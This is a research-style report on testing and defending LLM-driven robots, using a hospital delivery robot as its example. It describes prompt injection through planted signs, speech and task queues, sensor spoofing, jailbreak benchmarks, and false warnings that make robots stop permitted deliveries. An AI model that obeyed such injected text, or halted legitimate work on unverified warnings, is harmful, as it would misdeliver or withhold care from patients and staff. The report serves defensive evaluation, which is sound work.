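X is 1 if the robot can carry out the plan, S is 1 if every action passes the safety check, and A is 1 if every action is authorised. Each is 0 otherwise. H is therefore 1 when the robot can carry out a plan that passes the safety check but contains at least one unauthorised action.

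The AuthGuard-R defence uses two gates. The authorisation gate compares each action with the nurse's signed order, which lists permitted actions and numerical limits. The safety gate checks for physical danger. The robot moves only if both gates accept the action.

The developers first built 11 actions that were physically safe but unauthorised, choosing them to pass the safety check. That check alone accepted all 11, while the two gates together rejected them all and accepted all seven harmless actions. Because the attacks were chosen this way, the result illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. With only seven harmless actions tested, the true rate of wrongly rejected actions could be as high as about 35%.

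They then ran 240 attacks on two language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120. The gate rejected all 109 actions, even though Qwen proposed far more of them than Claude. This is good evidence that protection need not depend on the planner. The tests checked proposed actions in software, without a real or simulated robot to carry them out.

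The gate can fail when its policy is incomplete. In an earlier run, the robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the developers had left that condition out of the policy, so the gate accepted an attacker's instruction to return. After the developers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

The order also has to be specific enough. If it names a nurses' station but not a recipient, the robot can go to the authorised place and still give the medicine to the wrong person. To prevent this, the hospital would have to name the recipient in the order and have the robot check the badge of whoever takes the medicine.

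### A correct rule with a false map

All these checks depend on information about the robot's surroundings. Suppose an obstacle is half a metre ahead, but a sensor attack makes the map show five metres of clear floor. The stopping rule requires only 0.6 metres of clear floor, so it approves the movement, as it should given that map, and the robot hits the obstacle.

Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard has the same weakness. In their real-robot example, RoboGuard wrote no rule against colliding with a person until the robot had found that person and added them to its map. An attacker who could hide someone from the sensors could therefore prevent RoboGuard from writing the rule that protects that person. *AuthGuard-R* gives a similar example for authorisation. If the positioning software reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, the gate may approve the right action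 in the wrong room.

Comparing sensors can catch some false maps, but Liu and colleagues found only four attack records that involve the robot's world state, compared with eight defence records. They say researchers more often use the world state to make safety decisions than study how an attacker could corrupt it.

This is part of their argument that action checks can't replace protection earlier in the loop. A monitor may detect a dangerous movement but miss the planted memory, forged map or false claim from another robot that caused it. Even if the monitor stops the movement, the cause remains. If a planted memory keeps sending the hospital robot towards a forbidden room, the monitor can stop it every time, but the robot still won't deliver the samples.

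### When false warnings stop a cautious robot

An attacker can also exploit the robot's caution by using false warnings to make it stop, which is called semantic denial of service. An action check offers little protection, because standing still usually breaks no safety rule.

Steinberg and Gal tested this in April 2026 with four vision-language models controlling a simulated home robot. At each decision, the model received a picture of the room, its task, the conversation so far and a transcript of nearby speech that included the false warnings. It then chose one of 25 actions. They also tried seven versions of the robot's standing instructions, ranging from one that told the model to trust audio to one that told it to treat all audio as unreliable.

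The table shows the results for the five most effective warnings. "Disrupted" includes stopping, calling a person unnecessarily, and acknowledging the warning instead of continuing the task.

| Model | Stopped, audio trusted | Stopped, audio distrusted | Disrupted, audio distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70% | 2% | 27% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45% | 30% | 34% |
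| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84% | 10% | 98% |

Qwen usually spent its turn replying that it would ignore the warning, so counting only complete stops would make the defence look successful. Steinberg and Gal attribute 31.5 percentage points of Qwen's disruption to the attack, so the defence itself seems to have disrupted Qwen most of the time.

With the distrustful instructions, all four models also responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. This supports the conclusion that instructions alone can't separate false warnings from real ones. But it is hard to tell how much of the failure to respond was caused by the distrustful instructions, because across all the instructions, warnings that described a hazard without ordering a stop led to a stop only 2% to 11% of the time.

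Steinberg and Gal recommend, but didn't test, safeguards outside the language model, such as a check of the speaker's voice before transcription, hardware that can stop the robot, and a separate program to assess warnings. If the hospital lets anyone stop the robot, it could keep each stop brief and have the robot continue unless a sensor or staff member confirms the danger. An attacker could still cause short delays, but one false warning would no longer stop a delivery indefinitely.

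### The cost of delay and false stops

RoboGuard's check takes 7.59 seconds, which would hardly matter before a ten-minute delivery. A delay that long during a movement could make the check useless, so the hospital would need fast limits for braking even if it used a slower check on the plan.

False stops may be a larger problem. Suppose the hospital's robots make 1,000 deliveries a day and one delivery is attacked. At the 3.3% rate in the table, RoboGuard would intervene in about 33 harmless deliveries and at most one attacked delivery. Some cancellations could be avoided if the robot asked a person whenever RoboGuard intervened, but *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that robots which ask for help too readily can overwhelm their operators. Staff who have approved 33 harmless deliveries may approve the next one without checking it.

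## How should the tests differ?

Tests of sensor attacks and prompt injection should both end by checking what the robot did, but they need different controls and different early measurements. A laser test has to show that the light changed what the camera recorded, while a planted-document test has to show that the robot retrieved the text.

### Success in the plan and in the world

In their survey of embodied agents, Liu and colleagues recommend measuring each attack at two points. Let G be the attacker's goal, written as a condition that a plan or a final scene either meets or doesn't, such as "the samples go to the wrong building". Over N trials,

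P-ASR = (trials in which the plan meets G) / N

E-ASR = (trials in which the final scene meets G) / N

P-ASR is the attack success rate at the planning stage, and E-ASR is the rate after execution. Suppose a false notice changes the hospital robot's plan to the attacker's destination in 60 of 100 trials, and the samples end up there in 15. P-ASR is 60%, E-ASR is 15%, and the ratio between them is

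0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25

A quarter of the misled plans therefore became wrong deliveries.

This ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often the robot completes correct plans when nobody attacks it, because an unreliable robot fails to carry out good plans as well as bad ones. If it completes 90% of its correct plans, a ratio of 0.25 suggests that something, such as a check on destinations, stopped most of the misled plans. If it completes only 25%, the misled plans failed no more often than correct ones do, and better motors would make the attacks more dangerous.

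Nagaraja and colleagues measured attempted and completed rates in their simulated kitchen, which are close to these two measures but count actions instead of trials.

P-ASR is less useful for sensor attacks than for prompt injection. A false satellite position can leave the plan correct and still send the robot to the wrong place, so P-ASR could be zero while E-ASR is high. Many VLAs also don't write a plan, which leaves P-ASR nothing to measure. Tests of sensor attacks and prompt injection therefore need different intermediate measurements.

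| Stage | Sensor test | Text test |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Did the sensor's output change? | Did the complete text reach the model? |
| Interpretation | Did the robot's map, position or list of objects become wrong? | Did the plan adopt the attacker's goal? |
| Command | Did the controller receive a wrong movement? | Did the controller receive a command that serves the attacker's goal? |
| Result | Where did the robot and the samples end up? | Where did the robot and the samples end up? |

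The study of environmental jailbreaks by Li and colleagues separately checked whether the planted text was readable. Text-recognition software could read it in 91.4% of the pictures. When an attack fails on one of the other pictures, the reason may be that the model couldn't read the text.

### What does a sensor test need?

A sensor test needs real sensors, since the simulator in *Phantom Menace* greatly underestimated the damage that camera attacks did to a real arm. It also needs several distances, light levels and speeds. For example, three distances, three light levels and two speeds make 18 conditions. Testers should run these in random order, with and without the attack, so that the attack trials don't all happen at the same time of day and in the same weather.

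The control should be a harmless disturbance that resembles the attack. For a blinding laser, it could be an ordinary bright lamp. For a false satellite position, it could be the poor reception beside a tall building. For a printed patch, it should be a random pattern of the same size in the same place. When Yin and Zhang tested OpenVLA, such a pattern caused about a third of the added failures.

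Ordinary changes to a scene can make robots perform much worse, even without an attack. In their survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues describe VLATest, which generates simulated scenes with different lighting, camera positions and extra objects. Seven VLAs completed an average of 12.4% of trials on the easiest of its four tasks and 0.5% on the hardest. Testers could hardly measure an attack's effect on a robot that already fails this often.

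Testers can also remove the disturbance and put it back during a single run, as Han and colleagues did with a printed patch in front of a real arm. If the robot's behaviour changes each time, the changes are unlikely to be due to chance. This method works only if the robot can recover. In simulation, OpenVLA-OFT often failed to complete its task even after the patch was gone.

### What does a text test need?

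A text test should vary the wording, the source and the task. Samarakoon and colleagues varied the wording and the user's command, but they always put the text on a printed note in the same position on a table. The hospital should present the same sentences on a sign, in speech, in a delivery job and in a retrieved document. Any difference in the results would then come from the source, not the wording.

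The basic control is a neutral text, such as the "Have a nice day!" note in the basket test. It shows whether any text at all disrupts the robot, but not whether the robot still uses the text it needs. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and Zhou, 2026) addresses a similar problem for jailbreaks by pairing each harmful goal with a harmless one, so the same test measures both security and usefulness.

For prompt injection, each pair of trials could use the same words from different sources. The hospital robot should accept a new destination in a nurse's signed order and reject the same destination written on a wall. A robot that ignored all text would pass every attack trial but fail every trial with a genuine order.

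Text tests also have to run long enough. In the simulated kitchen, a claim of authority usually affected the robot's choices almost at once. But when a plain order had an effect, it first appeared at a median of step 20 of 30, so a ten-step test would have missed at least half of these cases. After a false warning, the robot always went back to its assigned job, so a test that checked only its last few actions could have missed the attack. If the robot stores text, testers should also watch its later deliveries.

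### What do both tests need?

Both need closed-loop runs, because a test on still pictures can't show whether a moving robot would correct a mistake or make it worse.

Testers also need to know how often the robot succeeds without an attack. Nagaraja and colleagues dropped two tasks because the robot had completed them in only 10% and 0% of runs with no attacker. In the environmental jailbreak study, DeepSeek-VL2's rate of successful plans fell only from 12% to 10% under attack, but this doesn't show that the model resisted the attack, because its success rate was already low. Liu and colleagues recommend testing every kind of attack on the same tasks, limited to those the robot completes when nobody interferes.

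Tests of a defence should count false stops, because a defence could prevent every misdelivery by never letting the robot move. They should also measure how much the defence slows the robot and how often the robot recovers after an intervention. Trials without an attack should include ordinary changes in the scene. For example, Wang and colleagues tested a defence that compares data from the camera with data from the arm's joints. They ran it under natural visual variation as well as under attack.

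Finally, the people who design the test attacks should know how the defence works. The testers should set the number of attempts in advance and publish it, since a defence that survives ten attempts may not survive a thousand. Liu and colleagues add that studies should record whether the planner and the model that checks it belong to the same family, because one attack might mislead both if they do.

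### From the simulator to the ward

Liu and colleagues propose three levels of testing. The second covers physical sensing, which isn't involved in an attack through text in a task queue. For digital prompt injection, the closest equivalent is a test that runs the hospital's real software while the robot stays parked.

| Level | Sensor attack | Digital prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulator | Software alters the simulated readings | Software adds text to a simulated job or document |
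| 2. Real inputs | Real sensors record the disturbance | Text passes through the real queue, with its permissions and filters |
| 3. Real robot | The robot drives while its sensors receive the disturbance | The robot drives after receiving the text |

A simulator can repeat a test thousands of times and record exactly where every object ends up. But simulated vision, motion, communication timing and emergency stops are often more reliable than those of a real robot. A defence that stops the robot instantly in simulation may therefore act too slowly on a real one.

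For dangerous trials on real robots, Liu and colleagues recommend safety cages, low speeds and forces, soft targets, and an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the system under test. After the Black Hat demonstration, testers can't rely on a spoken order alone to stop a robot.

The hospital should also use dummy samples, keep patients out of the area and disconnect the test robot from the live task queue. Testers should transmit false satellite signals only in a shielded room, so the signals can't affect anyone else's receiver.

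Testers also have to handle the results carefully. Li and colleagues told the developers of the affected models about the environmental jailbreaks, gave them 45 days before publication, and planned to share the harmful instructions only with accredited researchers.

### How many trials are enough?

If an attack works with probability p, the chance that it fails in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is the value of p that makes this chance 2.5%:

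p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For ten trials, this gives 1 − 0.025^0.1, or about 31%, so an attack that failed in all ten could still work almost a third of the time.

The formula also applies to false alarms. The filter that Dorzhiev tested blocked none of 20 harmless commands, so the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 17%. Some researchers calculate a one-sided limit, which replaces 0.025 with 0.05 and gives 26% for ten trials and 14% for 20.

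| Independent trials with no event | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 72 | 5% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 370 | 1% |

Nonzero results are uncertain too. In the invented example with 15 wrong deliveries in 100 trials, the 95% interval for E-ASR is about 9% to 24%.

By the same reasoning, Dorzhiev's two results for one attack on DeepSeek-V4-Flash were compatible. The attack succeeded in five of five runs and later in 61 of 100, but five out of five has a lower limit of about 48%, so the early 100% was not a precise estimate.

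### Why ten repeats may count as one trial

These limits assume that the trials are independent, but repeated tests on a single picture are not. Language models have a setting called temperature that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so the same picture and command should give the same answer every time. Small differences remain, partly because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

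If each picture gets m repeats, a common estimate of the number of independent trials is

effective trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Ten identical answers to one picture give 10 / (1 + 9) = 1 effective trial. With one trial and no successes, the upper limit is 97.5%, which rules out almost nothing.

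The basket test had 1,800 attack trials for each model. These contained 180 combinations of picture and command, drawn from 60 pictures, and only 20 different notes. The 180 combinations are useful for estimating how a model would respond to one of these notes on these tables, but the sample is closer to 20 for estimating its response to an untried note.

Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs as a practical baseline, which is good advice for measuring how a model whose answers vary responds to one text. But if the hospital can run only 100 trials and wants to know how its robot treats unauthorised text in general, it would learn more from trying 50 wordings twice each.

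Repeated trials on a real robot vary a little more, because the robot never stops in exactly the same place. But ten trips past one sign in one corridor still mostly test that sign and that corridor.

### What do existing benchmarks cover?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that lets researchers compare systems. The VLA safety survey by Li and colleagues lists 17 benchmarks relevant to robots. Fifteen run only in simulation, and the two that also use real robots, BadRobot and RoboPAIR, test jailbreaks.

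The survey also questions LIBERO, the simulator used for many of the results on patches and injected signals. Its test scenes are almost the same as its training scenes, so a model can score above 90% largely through memorisation. Results from LIBERO may therefore be a poor guide to how a robot would cope with attacks in unfamiliar surroundings. A newer version, LIBERO-PRO, changes the objects, goals and positions.

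The table compares the tests that come closest to covering both kinds of attack, along with three that cover only text.

| Test | Sensor side | Text side | Same tasks for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Fool | Patches and noise added to images | Changes to the user's instruction | Yes |
| *Manipulation Facing Threats* | Disturbed images and patches | Words and numbers in the picture | Yes |
| RIPA | False LiDAR distances | Text from images and transcribed speech | No |
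| Environmental jailbreak benchmark | None | Text pasted into pictures of homes | – |
| Guardrail benchmark by Wang and colleagues | None | Jailbreaks | – |
| RoboJailBench | None | Jailbreaks | – |

*When Alignment Fails* probably comes closest to a direct comparison. It tested all its attacks, called VLA-Fool, on one OpenVLA model and the LIBERO tasks. Adding text after the user's instruction made the model fail 71% to 82% of tasks, depending on the text, while adding text before the instruction made it fail 41%. A patch that imitated an ordinary object made it fail 75%, and image noise made it fail 48% to 85%, depending on the kind of noise. Attacks that changed both the picture and the instruction made it fail at least 96%.

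These figures can't show which channel is more dangerous. Every failed task counted as a successful attack, and the main results don't include a failure rate without an attack. Random strings of code caused more failures than a direct instruction to abandon the task, so many of the failures probably happened because the injected text disrupted the model, not because the model followed it. The tests also stopped after 200 steps, while other LIBERO studies allow up to 520 for the longest tasks, so some runs may have failed because they ran out of time.

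*Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) compared disturbed images, written text and patches on six simulated tasks. All three had broadly similar effects on OpenVLA, increasing its failures and the number of steps it needed. But they all came through the camera, so the study doesn't cover text in a document or task queue.

RIPA used a different task for its text and speech tests than for its LiDAR test, in which software inserted false distances after the sensor. VLA-Risk, another benchmark in the survey, covers both images and language in 3,784 simulated runs, also without a physical sensor.

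A combined test could include some features of the text-only benchmarks. The environmental jailbreak benchmark includes 1,632 harmless instructions as well as malicious ones. Wang and colleagues compare the final state of the simulated objects with the intended state when a task defines one, and use GPT-4o to judge the robot's actions only for the other tasks.

No published benchmark seems to test both real sensor attacks and digital prompt injection on the same robot and tasks. Liu and colleagues call for one that would also cover false maps, planted memories and attacks that spread between robots, with records of what happened at every stage.

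### A test plan for the hospital robot

The hospital could carry out a small version of such a test in five steps:

1. Choose 20 deliveries with different routes, loads and times of day, and keep those that the robot completes at least nine times out of ten without interference.
2. Write down what counts as a wrong delivery, a false stop and an unsafe movement, and which results would keep the robot off the wards.
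3. Run the same deliveries under every condition in the table below, first in a simulator, then with real inputs and finally in a closed corridor and yard.
4. Repeat the tests with each defence switched on, using attacks designed by people who know how it works.
5. Report the number of different routes, texts and disturbances as well as the number of trials, and give a 95% interval for each rate.

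| Condition | What to measure |
|---|---|
| No interference | Completed deliveries, false stops and average delay |
| Harmless disturbance of a sensor | The same, plus how often the sensor alarm goes off |
| Sensor attack | How often the reading becomes false, the gap between the robot's true and calculated positions, and where the samples end up |
| Neutral text | How often the plan changes |
| Genuine text from an authorised source | How often the robot follows it correctly |
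| Unauthorised text on a sign or in speech | How often the text reaches the model, changes the plan and causes a wrong delivery |
| Unauthorised text through software | The same, plus how many later deliveries and other robots it affects |

For each unsafe movement, the hospital should also record the speed and force of any contact. Counting collisions alone would give a brush against a wall the same weight as a blow to a person.

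The number of trials depends on the risk the hospital will accept. To show that an attack causes a wrong delivery less than about 5% of the time, the hospital would need 72 varied trials of the attack with no wrong deliveries. To show that false stops affect less than about 1% of harmless deliveries, it would need about 370 harmless deliveries with no false stops, which it could collect from supervised everyday work.

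The hospital should repeat the text tests whenever the robot's maker changes the language model, because different models obeyed different notes in the basket test. It should repeat the sensor tests after a change of camera, receiver or route. It should repeat both sets after a change to the software that connects the sensors to the language model.
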